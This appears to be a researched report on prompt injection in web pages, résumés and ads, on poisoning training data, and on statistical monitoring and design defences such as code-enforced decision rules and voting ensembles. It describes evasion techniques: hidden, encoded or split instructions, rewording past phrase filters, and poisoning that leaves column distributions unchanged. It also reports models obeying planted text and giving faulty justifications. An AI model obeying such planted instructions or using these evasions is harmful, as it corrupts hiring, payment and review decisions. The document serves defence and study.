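Google published the results of its own search of Common Crawl in April 2026. It used known phrases to find candidates, its Gemini model to judge their intent, and people to check the results. The search found pranks, search-engine manipulation and a few attempts to steal data or delete files, most of them crude. The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

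The security company Forcepoint reported similar findings the same week, including a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tools.

### How often do models obey what is on real pages?

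Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow such injections. They took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, giving each model every page in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models did so in 4.2% of runs, and closed commercial models in 0.6%.

Models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received plain text (8% for small models), but only 1.1% when they received the page's code, which can show that a passage is hidden. The lower rate for page code is partly misleading, since about a fifth of those runs failed, often because the page was too long for the model.

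In six runs, the model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway.

The 1.6% figure is probably a poor guide to business software. Most of these injections ask for something absurd, such as a list of random numbers, which a model can easily recognise as unrelated to its task. But a sentence that makes a supplier look slightly safer fits the task of rating suppliers. The models in the test also only wrote summaries, so no result depended on a score or threshold.

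Tests of payment instructions produced higher rates. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two live campaigns that planted text for AI agents. In Zscaler's isolated test environment, 4 of 26 models made the payment that one campaign asked for, and two misjudged a fake website. These results also measure compliance and don't show that a real customer's agent ever paid.

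### A scam page written for an AI advertisement reviewer

In December 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page designed to influence AI systems that decide whether to approve advertisements. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text included a claim that the advertisement had already passed a review and an instruction to approve it.

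The page contained 24 separate attempts to deliver this message. Some of the text was invisible or off-screen, some was encoded or split into pieces, and some appeared only when a script ran after the page loaded. Other parts repeated the message in several languages. A filter might block most of these versions, but the scammer needs only one to reach the model.

The scam could work only if an advertising platform used a language model as a reviewer, the model read the linked page and followed its hidden text, and no other check stopped the advertisement. Unit 42 observed only the page. Unit 42 calls the case the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review in a heading, but says in the body text that it knows of no confirmed success against a deployed reviewer. The page's presence online is not evidence either way, because the scammer controlled the page and needed approval only for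 the advertisement.

Of Unit 42's detections, 9.5% were attempts to get past content moderation and 28.6% were meant to produce irrelevant output. These figures cover only what one company's products detected, so they don't measure how many advertisements are affected. In 37.8% of the detections, the text was in plain view, often in a footer that few people read, so detectors that look for hidden text can miss it.

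### Did anyone get a different decision?

Zhang and colleagues had no records of who got an interview, and they chose not to test injections on live hiring systems. Microsoft's count of promotional memory prompts doesn't include purchases. Because neither source measures outcomes, the remaining evidence about them comes from individual stories.

The Star describes a graduate who got one interview from about 60 applications. After she added hidden instructions to her résumé, she got six interviews and a job from about 30 applications. If the hidden text had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large in her favour only about once in 200 times. But the second group of jobs may have suited her better, and reporters are more likely to hear from people for whom the trick seemed to work. Another applicant got five interviews within days of adding a prompt, but at least one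 recruiter rejected him after finding it.

Recruiters who spoke to Dodds thought the trick was mostly futile. Leaming said that it had a reasonable chance of working two years earlier but now had very little, and that his company would catch the text. But he can know only about the attempts his company caught, and The Star reports that some prompts got past ManpowerGroup's checks and were discovered only later.

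Detection can also lead to penalties. Mondaq's *AI Prompt Injections* reports that a Brazilian court found white text in a petition telling the court's AI tools not to challenge the document, and fined the two lawyers responsible.

There is no figure for how often hidden text gets a résumé past the cut-off, but employers could measure this after a vacancy closes, without affecting any applicant. They could rescore each flagged résumé that passed, with the hidden text removed, and count how many now fall below the cut-off. They would also need to rescore some unchanged résumés, because scores can vary by chance.

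## What do statistical checks on data and outputs catch, and what do they miss?

Statistical checks look for any unusual change in the data or the scores, whereas hidden-text detectors look for one kind of manipulation. Statistical checks can therefore also catch a broken data feed. A company can run them before it accepts new data, before it releases a retrained model, and while the model is in use.

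### Checks before ingestion

*Data Validation for Machine Learning*, a 2019 paper by Breck and colleagues at Google, describes a system that hundreds of product teams used to check several petabytes of data a day before it entered machine-learning models. Such systems compare each record with a schema, which states what type of value each column may contain and sets loose limits, such as that an age can't be negative.

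For the lender whose model reads a single income figure, the usual checks would catch some faults and let others through:

| Check | Catches | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Type of value | Text in the income column | Any number |
| Range, up to 1,000 thousand dollars | An income in dollars (60,000) | A monthly income (5), an earlier job (40) |
| Missing values | Blank incomes | Zeros that stand for blanks |
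| Duplicates | The same row twice | A copy that differs by one cent |
| Records per source | A feed that stops, or thousands of planted rows | Three planted rows |
| Median per source | A supplier that switches to monthly incomes | One applicant's wrong income |

Fixed limits go out of date. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Moving Fast With Broken Data*, give a formula for limits that follow recent data:

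average of the last 7 days ± z × standard deviation of those 7 days

Suppose a supplier portal delivers 100 invoices on each weekday and 20 on each weekend day. The average is 77 and the standard deviation is 36, so with z = 3 the limits are −31 and 185. The portal could deliver nothing, or 80 planted invoices on top of the usual 100, without triggering an alert. Comparing Mondays only with other Mondays would allow much tighter limits.

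The same paper describes how engineers at Meta received an alert each time the share of filled-in values in a column fell by more than 30%. So many were false alarms that the engineers silenced the alerts and eventually gave up the method. Their models read tens of thousands of columns, at least one of which is almost always broken, and a model often works just as well without an unimportant column. *Auto-Validate* (Song, 2021) found that existing checks on text values also raised many false alarms, and proposed learning the usual patterns of machine-generated text from a company's other tables.

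Shankar and colleagues replaced the Meta alerts with GATE, a method that groups columns that normally move together and raises an alert only when a whole group looks abnormal. They tested it on two Instagram datasets of about a month each, with every method set to catch 90% of the days that led to a bad model. Compared with an earlier method, GATE's alerts were correct 2.9 times as often on one dataset and 1.3 times as often on the other. The 2.9 is a rough figure because that dataset had only about five to ten bad days, depending on how severe a failure had to be to count. GATE also helped engineers who had spent days searching more than 10,000 columns for the cause of a drop in performance. Many columns in the most abnormal group concerned audio, which led the engineers to a sound-related bug.

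Grouping columns helps detect broken software, which tends to affect many related columns. But GATE averages the deviations within each group, so a single column that is ten standard deviations from normal adds only 0.2 to the average of a group of 50. This makes it less suited to detecting an attacker, who may need to change only one column.

### Removing suspicious training records

A company can also try to remove planted records before training. The simplest method drops outliers, records far from the rest. If a supplier's invoices average 1,000 dollars with a standard deviation of 200, a limit of three standard deviations removes a record for 5,000 dollars but keeps a planted record for 1,100 dollars with the false label "not fraud", because the amount is ordinary. An attacker who wants a normal-looking invoice to pass later has good reason to plant normal-looking records. Tighter limits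 would mostly remove legitimate but unusual records, such as a new supplier's first invoices.

Another defence guides the training with a small set of trusted records whose labels someone has verified. For example, the algorithm can give less weight to records that make the model less accurate on the trusted set. This works against planted records that make the model less accurate overall. But if the attacker targets a type of invoice that occurs once in 1,000 records, a random trusted set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none, and the algorithm then can't detect the damage. Reject On Negative Impact can miss these attacks for the same reason.

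Planted data can even leave the distribution of every column exactly as it was. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, do this by changing how often two features occur together. The same arithmetic works for the invoice records. Suppose someone relabels 30 frauds with a changed bank account as "not fraud", and 30 honest invoices with an unchanged account as "fraud":

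| | Fraud, before | Not fraud, before | Fraud, after | Not fraud, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed account | 60 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Unchanged account | 40 | 860 | 70 | 830 |

The 1,000 invoices still include 100 with changed accounts and 100 that are fraudulent, so checking either column alone finds no change. But the share of invoices with changed accounts that are fraudulent has fallen from 60% to 30%, so a retrained model will give a changed account less weight.

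Many companies could check how the columns in their data relate to each other and to the label, if they have trustworthy older figures for comparison. A table with 50 columns has only 1,225 pairs of columns, and comparing each column with the label takes one calculation per column. Mohus and colleagues, who tested their attack on image generators, consider it infeasible to check every combination of features. That is true of a table with 20,000 columns, which has about 200 million pairs.

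### Before a retrained model goes into use

Companies usually test a retrained model on recent records held out of training. A fault that corrupted the training data has probably corrupted those records too, so the bad model passes, as Shankar and colleagues point out. Kaspersky's experiment on its own mail filter had the same weakness.

A fixed set of verified cases avoids this if the people and software that supply the training data can't change the set. However, it won't contain newer types of fraud, so the company also needs recent test data.

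Comparing the old and new models' individual decisions can also reveal changes that comparing their accuracy would miss. Two models that each classify 9,800 of 10,000 invoices correctly can disagree on as many as 400. If most of the disagreements involve one supplier or one type of invoice, someone should look at the training records for that supplier or type.

A company can detect gradual poisoning by rescoring known cases after each retraining, if it compares the results with the scores recorded for the first approved model. If it allows a change of up to 0.03, the invoice whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.73 and then to 0.71 would trigger an alert at the second retraining.

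The number of known cases needed depends on how narrow the attack is. If it changes a share q of all decisions, the chance that n randomly chosen known cases include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If new data changes the results for 0.1% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 known cases has a 63% chance of including at least one affected case, and a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance. Random cases would almost certainly miss the effect of Alparslan's copied rows, which changed the prediction for one target and left overall performance almost unchanged. Cases that an attacker would care about, such as invoices with a new bank account that score just above the threshold, are a better choice. Even these would miss a backdoor unless one of them happened to contain its marker.

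Scoring the same cases every day after release can reveal changes that involve no retraining, such as a faulty feed or an altered reference table. The cases have to go through the same lookups as real invoices, because sending stored input values straight to the model would bypass the faulty feed. If the feature uses a language model, scores may vary by chance, so the company should first score each case several times to learn the normal variation. It can then average repeated scores to reduce that variation. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.03, averaging nine reduces it to 0.01.

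### The population stability index

Once a model is in use, the company can compare the distribution of its inputs or scores with an earlier period. Banks often use the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum covers all bands, such as ten score ranges. *Metric Hub* (2026) gives the usual interpretation that a PSI below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and more than 0.2 a significant one. Others set the threshold for a significant change at 0.25.

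Suppose a lender's approvals rise from 20% to 30% of applications. With two bands, approved and rejected,

PSI = 0.10 × ln(0.30 / 0.20) + (−0.10) × ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ 0.041 + 0.013 = 0.054

This PSI is well below 0.1, although approvals have risen by half. Approvals would have to reach about 34% to trigger the first alert, and roughly double from their original level to trigger the second. Changes in rare outcomes are even easier to miss. If a payment system blocks 2% of payments instead of 1%, twice as many customers have a payment refused, but the PSI is only 0.007.

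The index can also be too sensitive. If a category appears in only one of the two periods, the formula gives infinity. This is useful when a feed renames "self-employed", but less useful when one customer has an unusual job. Small samples also raise the index. With ten bands and a large reference sample, the average PSI is about 9/n for n new records, even if nothing has changed. At 50 records a day, that is 0.18, which is close to the upper alert level.

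### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test takes account of the number of records. It asks how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if the old and new data came from the same distribution. The software typically raises an alert if the answer, called the p-value, is below 5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test measures the difference as

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

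F(x) is the share of records with a value up to x. If 40% of the old invoices and 55% of the new ones were for 500 dollars or less, and this is the largest gap at any value, D is 0.15. With 100 records in each sample, the test raises an alert when D exceeds about 0.19, so this difference could be chance. With 1,000 records in each, the limit is 0.06 and the same difference triggers an alert. With 100,000 in each, the limit is 0.006, and almost any real difference will exceed it.

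du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give an example with 100,000 bank customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability, though few bankers would care about the difference. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, found a harmless difference in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers had used for years. The sixes in its training images lean slightly further to the right than those in its test images.

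du Pisanie and colleagues propose an effect size, which doesn't depend on the number of records:

Γ = Σ q × |P − q| / √(q × (1 − q))

Here q is the old share of a band and P is the new one. They recommend an alert above 0.1. The measures compare as follows:

| Change | PSI | Effect size | KS test with 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals rise from 20% to 30% | 0.054 | 0.25 | Alert |
| Blocked payments rise from 1% to 2% | 0.007 | Just above 0.10 | Alert |
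| Men rise from 50% to 50.5% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | Alert |

On these three changes, the effect size gives the most sensible answers, though like the other two measures it can't identify the cause.

Running many tests creates false alarms. A company that tests 50 columns every day at the 5% level can expect two or three false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each column raises an alert only when its p-value is below 0.1%. This prevents most false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect.

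### Detection rates, false alarms and delays

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, compared five methods on simulated daily batches of census records. To measure false alarms, Singh drew 30 days of records from unchanged data. To measure detection, he shifted the age column gradually over ten days, by between 5 and 20 years. The detection figures below are for batches of 200 records a day:

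| Method | False-alarm days out of 30, with 50 records a day | The same, with 200 a day | Days of a 5-year shift detected | Days of a 20-year shift detected | Delay for a 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alert above 0.2 | 30 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% | 2.6 days |
| KS test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 2.0 days |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 8% | 74% | 3.6 days |
| Classifier that tries to separate old from new records | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% | 6.4 days |
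| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | No detection |

The KS test did best overall, but its false-alarm rate looks too low. The data had 14 columns, and testing each one independently at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about half of all days. Singh gives identical false-alarm figures with and without the Bonferroni correction, so the "uncorrected" test probably already included a correction. PSI is useless at the usual alert level with fewer than about 200 records a day.

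Maximum mean discrepancy compares all the columns at once, and it never detected the change in age, even when it was 20 years. A method that compares all the columns together can be poor at detecting a change in just one.

Rabanser and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on images. Their best method applied KS tests to the model's output probabilities instead of the raw inputs. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. When a change affected only 10% of the images, these rates fell to 25%, 54% and 66%. The attack that disabled SpamBayes involved an even smaller share, with planted messages making up 1% of the training set. The researchers do not present their method as a defence against deliberate attacks, since an attacker could look for changes that do not affect the tested values.

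Other detectors track the model's error rate, which requires knowing the true outcomes. In a benchmark in *What Changed?* (2026), the widely used detector DDM missed only 5% of changes at its default settings but had a false-alarm rate of 65%. It raised false alarms on unchanged data at every setting tried. A second detector, Page–Hinkley, could avoid false alarms, but then missed every change in one standard test stream, and a third, ADWIN, missed 60% of them.

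Most of these results come from simulations. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 publications that present a monitoring method or tool. Of these, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 tested the method or tool offline or under controlled conditions, and only 9 tested it on a live system.

### Why averages miss targeted changes

Suppose the invoice feature scores 10,000 invoices a month and holds 5% of them. One supplier sends 20 invoices a month, and the software normally holds half of these because the supplier's bank details keep changing. After an attack, it holds none of the 20. The overall rate falls from 5.0% to 4.9%, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of about 0.00002. For that supplier alone, the chance of no holds in 20 invoices is normally about one in a million.

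Checking each segment separately can catch problems that an average hides. HMRC's overall complaint figures, for example, did not reveal the wrongly suspended payments. Changes can also cancel each other out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a loan portfolio in which one column shifts towards higher risk and another towards lower risk, so the average risk stays about the same.

But small segments provide little evidence. If the software normally holds 5% of a supplier's invoices, there is a 36% chance that it will hold none of 20 invoices in a month even if nothing has changed. A company that tests each of its 500 suppliers at the 5% level would get up to 25 false alarms a month. With the Bonferroni correction, it would get almost none and still catch the one-in-a-million case.

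Comparing data by source works best when the sources should look alike. If clerks receive held invoices at random, they should label about the same share as fraud. If each clerk reviews 100 invoices and most label about 60 as fraud, a clerk who labels only 30 is almost certainly not doing so by chance. That clerk may be careless, badly trained or an accomplice, and someone can find out by reviewing a few of the cases again.

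Attackers have the most to gain near the decision threshold, so two score bands should meet there. Suppose the threshold is 0.70. If one band runs from 0.65 to 0.75, a fraudster who adjusts an invoice until it scores 0.69 instead of 0.72 doesn't change any band's share of invoices. If two bands meet at 0.70, the company might notice that the band just below has grown from 100 invoices to 140 while the one just above has shrunk from 90 to 50. Honest suppliers who learn the rules could cause the same pattern, for example by splitting large bills.

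### When true outcomes arrive months later

A bank may wait weeks for customers to report fraud, and a lender may wait a year to see who repays. Accuracy figures calculated before then can be misleading, because unreported fraud counts as legitimate. The sales-forecasting system designed in *Phorecaster365* (2026) therefore calculates performance only once the outcomes are final. Until then, it monitors whether the data are fresh and complete, whether units or categories have changed, and whether predictions look implausible.

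Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, lists seven signals that a company can use before the outcomes are known:

| Signal | Delay | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of scores | Minutes to hours | Fraud that gets ordinary scores |
| Distribution of inputs | Almost none | New kinds of fraud with ordinary inputs |
| The model's confidence | Almost none | Confident mistakes |
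| Disagreement between models | Almost none | Mistakes that all the models make |
| Manual reviews, overrides and complaints | Days to weeks | New policies or staff can have the same effect |
| Early outcomes | Days to weeks | Early reports may not be typical |
| Substitute labels, such as card-network alerts | Almost none | Errors in the substitute, which attackers can exploit |

In the invoice example, a rise in overrides may show that the software is holding too many honest invoices. Overrides can't reveal the forged invoices it pays, because clerks never see them.

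To use early outcomes, a bank has to know how quickly complaints normally arrive. If 40% of fraud victims usually complain within two weeks, 30 complaints by then suggest 75 frauds in total. If the fraudsters have switched to targeting cardholders who rarely read their statements, only 20% may complain that early, and the same 30 complaints would mean 150 frauds.

Solozobov tested the first three signals on about 590,000 online payments. They detected every month in which he had added noise to the inputs, but none of the months in which he had changed only the fraud labels. The second result was certain in advance, because the signals depend only on the inputs and the model, and he had changed neither. For the same reason, no check on inputs and scores can detect that payments which look the same as before are now more often fraudulent.

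The perfect detection rate is limited evidence because it covers only ten altered months. The test counted a detection when the combined signal differed enough from its value for the same month without the noise, and a real bank would have no noise-free copy to compare against. The published figures also imply that the PSI of the scores exceeded 0.1 in two of the five untouched months but was only about 0.08 in the first month with noise. A bank that investigated whenever this PSI exceeded 0.1 would have checked two untouched months and missed the first altered one.

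In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, but no monitor of its inputs gave a reliable signal. With 22 columns under test, a few alerts appeared before anything had changed. A detector that used true outcomes raised an alert soon after precision began to fall when those outcomes arrived immediately. A week's delay in the outcomes postponed the alert by several rounds of data. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, the detector raised no alert during the simulation.

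Companies can learn some true outcomes sooner by investigating a sample of cases. Rabanser and colleagues suggest choosing the new records that look least like the old ones and checking whether the model still classifies them correctly. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the records. This works well for finding out whether a visible change in the data does harm, but it would miss fraud that resembles ordinary business.

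For the invoice feature, someone could phone suppliers, using numbers already on file, to confirm the bank accounts on invoices the software has paid. If fraud rises from 0.5% to 1% of paid invoices, 200 random calls would find about two cases instead of one, a difference too small to notice. If all 200 calls instead covered invoices with a recently changed account, and fraud in that group had risen from 10% to 20%, they would find about 40 cases instead of 20, a clear sign of trouble. The calls would also give the company 200 verified labels for the next retraining.

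## How can a system be designed so that content has limited influence?

Statistical checks can miss a single planted row or persuasive sentence. A company can also design its software to limit the damage from content that gets past them.

The basic principle, which Roy and colleagues apply to résumés, is that submitted content may supply evidence but may not change the decision rule. Language models don't reliably follow this principle, so the software around them has to enforce it.

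Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose a similar principle for AI agents. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text should not be able to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that better training or detection will make general-purpose agents reliably safe, and recommend restricting what each agent can do.

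### The model reads, ordinary code decides

Suppose a job has five requirements. The software doesn't ask the model whether to interview the applicant. It asks about each requirement and accepts only the answers "met", "not met" and "unclear". Ordinary code then applies the employer's rule:

shortlist if, for every requirement j, eⱼ = "met" or wⱼ = 1

Here eⱼ is the model's answer, and wⱼ is 1 if the employer has waived the requirement for this applicant. Only authorised staff can set wⱼ, using a form behind a login. The model can't change wⱼ, so it stays the same even if an applicant writes in the résumé that the employer has relaxed the requirements.

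That sentence may still lead the model to answer "met". Three possible answers to each of five questions give 243 possible outputs, and no résumé can make the software accept anything else, such as a command to reject a rival. But one of those outputs is "met" for all five questions, which is what the applicant wants.

Recording qualifications (e) and waivers (w) separately also makes the records more useful. An applicant who has a qualification and one who received a waiver both reach the shortlist. Roy and colleagues point out that if the record mixes the two, a reviewer can't tell whether an applicant got through on merit, by permission or by mistake.

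The software should also read each résumé separately, so that one applicant's text can't affect the assessment of another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a folder for invoices. A separate model call reads each file and returns only yes or no, so the worst a malicious file can do is be counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a real one. This is less reassuring for résumés, because an applicant benefits when a requirement is wrongly marked "met".

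Some tasks need an answer that isn't on a fixed list, such as the account number on an invoice. For these, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a design with two models. One reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The other plans the work and can use tools, but receives only a placeholder for the extracted value, which ordinary code fills in at the last moment. Instructions in the invoice therefore can't reach the model that controls payments. The software will still pass on a fraudster's account number if the invoice contains one, so it has to compare the number with the one on file.

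Code can also limit how far a text moves a score. Suppose a language model reads the letter that comes with an invoice and may adjust the fraud score. The code could allow any increase but limit decreases to at most 0.03. The invoice that scored 0.75 would then score at least 0.72, and the software would still hold it. Only invoices that score between 0.70 and 0.73 before the adjustment could get through because of a letter.

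### Six ways of asking for a judgment

A rule in code works only if the model's answers are accurate. Roy and colleagues tested such accuracy with 210 synthetic résumés for 14 jobs. Each job had a basic résumé that met every requirement, seven versions with one to three required qualifications removed, and seven with one to three preferred qualifications added. Four models judged them in six ways: a yes/no recommendation, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a list of qualifications marked present or absent, a choice between two résumés, and a ranking of four.

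The table shows what happened when an applicant lost three required qualifications. The last column gives the score cut-off that best matched each model's own yes/no recommendations:

| Model | Jobs where yes/no recommendations became less favourable | Jobs where the score fell | Matching cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 73 |
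| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 73 |

Scores were much more sensitive to changes in a résumé than yes/no recommendations were. Weakening a résumé for a software engineering job lowered MiniMax's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but MiniMax still recommended it every time. The model failed to enforce the job's requirements even without an attack, which is a good reason to enforce them in code. Cut-offs also differ between models, so a score of 60 is a pass from MiniMax but a fail from DeepSeek. An employer that changes models has to set its threshold again.

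The list of qualifications fits the formula above best, but its accuracy varied by model. When required qualifications were missing, DeepSeek detected this 87% of the time and MiniMax only 26%. With MiniMax, even a strict rule in code would let many unqualified applicants through.

When comparing two résumés, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second. DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time when it came first. Software that needs such comparisons can run each one twice, reversing the order the second time, and send the pair to a person if the results differ.

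### Permissions and marked text

Roy and colleagues also tested whether people without permission could change the rule. In one test, an ordinary user asked the model to drop a mandatory requirement for one candidate and shortlist them. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models complied 65% of the time. Adding explicit permissions, which either barred all users from changing the rule or allowed only certain roles to do so, reduced the rate to 6%. Replacing every space in the user's text with a symbol, to distinguish it throughout from the rest of the prompt, reduced the rate further, to about 1%.

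A model that refused every request would do just as well on this test, so the researchers also sent requests from authorised users. Three of the four models granted all of them. Users who falsely claimed to be administrators rarely succeeded, because the application supplied their real identities separately.

But in this design, the application establishes who the user is, while the permissions are only sentences in a prompt, which the model may not follow. If the waiver is a database field that only certain staff can set, text that influences the model can't grant it, and an insider would have to get past the login. Roy and colleagues also conclude that the application must enforce permissions for important actions.

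In reported tests, compliance with instructions hidden in résumés fell from about 96% to under 6% when the model was warned that the résumé was untrusted. Some of the tests combined this warning with boundary markers, marked spaces or an encoding of the whole text. The hidden text contained an order to make a favourable decision, a claim that a manager had approved an exception, or an instruction to accept related experience as sufficient.

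The results varied by model. MiniMax and DeepSeek complied much less often when the prompt combined a warning with marked spaces. GPT-OSS never complied when warned, even without the marking. Nemotron kept complying despite both. The 96% can't be an average over all four models, since GPT-OSS seldom complied even without protection, and the under-6% figure probably doesn't describe Nemotron. So an employer has to test the model it plans to use.

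The models also gave faulty justifications for all 93 decisions they reversed. MiniMax made 42 of these reversals, DeepSeek 24, Nemotron 19 and GPT-OSS 8. When the decision stayed the same, a new fault appeared in the justification in only 8 of 2,098 cases (0.4%).

Code can prevent some of these faults. A model might mark a requirement "not met" and still shortlist the applicant. This contradiction can't happen if code calculates the decision from the model's assessment. But if the attack changes "not met" to "met", the code will apply the employer's rule correctly to a false finding.

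### What the ResumeShield test assumes

ResumeShield, Barach's open-source tool, combines filters with a "fence", a pair of markers around the résumé and an instruction to treat everything between them as data. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé, so that an applicant can't close the fence early. Barach tested it on 72 synthetic résumés with injected instructions, half of them reworded to avoid the filter:

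| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Deleting known instruction phrases | 61% |
| Deleting text that isn't visible on the page | 33% |
| All filters together | 17% |
| Fence without filters | 0% |

The 0% is an assumption of the test, because Barach's simulated screener is designed never to follow instructions inside the fence. He acknowledges that the fence would work only partly on a real model, and Nemotron's results show how far a real model can be from 0%. The filter results are more informative, because they show that reworded instructions can get past a list of known phrases. The fence is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to add, but an employer shouldn't expect it to stop every attack.

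*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that seemingly strong defences have often failed once attackers designed new attacks against them.

### Why separation doesn't stop false evidence

Suppose an applicant writes that she has ten years of experience when she has two. The model treats the claim as evidence and enters 10 in the right field, and the code correctly finds that 10 exceeds the required five. Every part of the system has worked as intended, but the result is wrong. Barach describes visible false claims as a verification problem, which separating instructions from data cannot solve.

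A system can limit the influence of content by taking important inputs from sources that the interested party can't alter. A licensing body can confirm a nurse's registration, and a supplier can confirm a new bank account if a clerk calls the number already on file. When checking every claim would cost too much, an employer can limit what an unverified claim achieves, so that it might be enough for an interview but not for a job offer.

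### Limiting the influence of each training record

A planted training record is false evidence, and often no independent source exists to check it against. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) therefore limits how much any one record can affect the result. The method splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote. A hash, a number calculated from the record itself, determines which part each record goes into, so an added record can affect only one model and change at most one vote.

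This gives a guarantee for each prediction. If the winning answer gets n₁ votes and the runner-up gets n₂, the result can't change as long as the number of added or removed records is at most

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that an invoice is fraudulent. Nineteen added records can change at most 19 votes, which at worst leaves the result at 51 to 49. A twentieth could produce a tie. The guarantee holds whatever the records contain and however much the attacker knows. Altering an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, so it can affect two models. The guarantee therefore covers only nine altered records.

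The cost is accuracy, because each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on two standard image collections. The last column shows how many added or removed images the system could withstand on at least half of the test images while still classifying them correctly:

| Training data | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guarantee for half the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
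| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 96% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photos | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photos | 250 | 56% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photos | 1,000 | 45% | None |

The 1,200 digit models and 1,000 photo models each learned from about 50 images, which was enough for digits but not for photos. Using more models doesn't guarantee more protection, because weak models disagree and the winning margin shrinks.

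Wang and Feizi (2023) found in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that accuracy on a harder task, with 1,000 kinds of image, fell from 52.5% for a single model to 35.9% for three voting models and 18.3% for 16. They suggest choosing the number of models by estimating how many records one model needs to be accurate and dividing the size of the dataset by that number.

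In fraud detection, the number of known frauds is likely to limit how many models a company can use. If a company divides 10,000 past invoices, 50 of them fraudulent, among 100 models, about 60 models will get no fraudulent invoices. Those models will presumably vote "not fraud" every time, so the system will never hold an invoice. With five models, each would get about ten fraudulent invoices, but even a unanimous vote would be guaranteed to withstand only two added records.

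Having several models vote can give more protection than is guaranteed, because one bad record rarely changes a model's vote. Wang and Feizi planted 32 images with a backdoor marker among 1.28 million. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against a single model and 23% of the time against 16 voting models, even though the guarantee for 16 models covers at most eight images. With 384 planted images, the attack succeeded at least 97% of the time against both.

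If the records are reliable and only the labels may be wrong, accuracy falls much less, because every model can learn from all the records without their labels. On the photos, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy and, for half of the test images, withstood 392 changed labels. This would suit a company that worries more about a dishonest clerk mislabeling invoices than about forged invoices. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, found that so many models may not be necessary. By calculating how many wrong labels it takes to change each model's vote, they could guarantee resistance to up to 26.5% more label changes with ten models than with 1,000. Their main results apply to a theoretical kind of neural network with unlimited width.

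A company could also assign records by supplier, so that all of one supplier's invoices train the same model. A supplier who sent 1,000 misleading invoices could then change at most one vote, though a fraudster with 20 supplier accounts could change up to 20.

### Voting on retrieved documents

A few planted passages can have a large effect on a model that reads all its documents together. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) altered passages that a small language model used to check facts. The model was fooled 0.4% of the time with no altered passages, 36% with one, 54% with two and 72% with three.

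RobustRAG, a method by Xiang and colleagues, uses voting to limit the influence of any one retrieved passage. It divides the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. With six passages in three groups, one planted passage can affect only one of the three answers. Two correct answers may use different words, so the software counts keywords instead of whole answers. Each answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word. The model then writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

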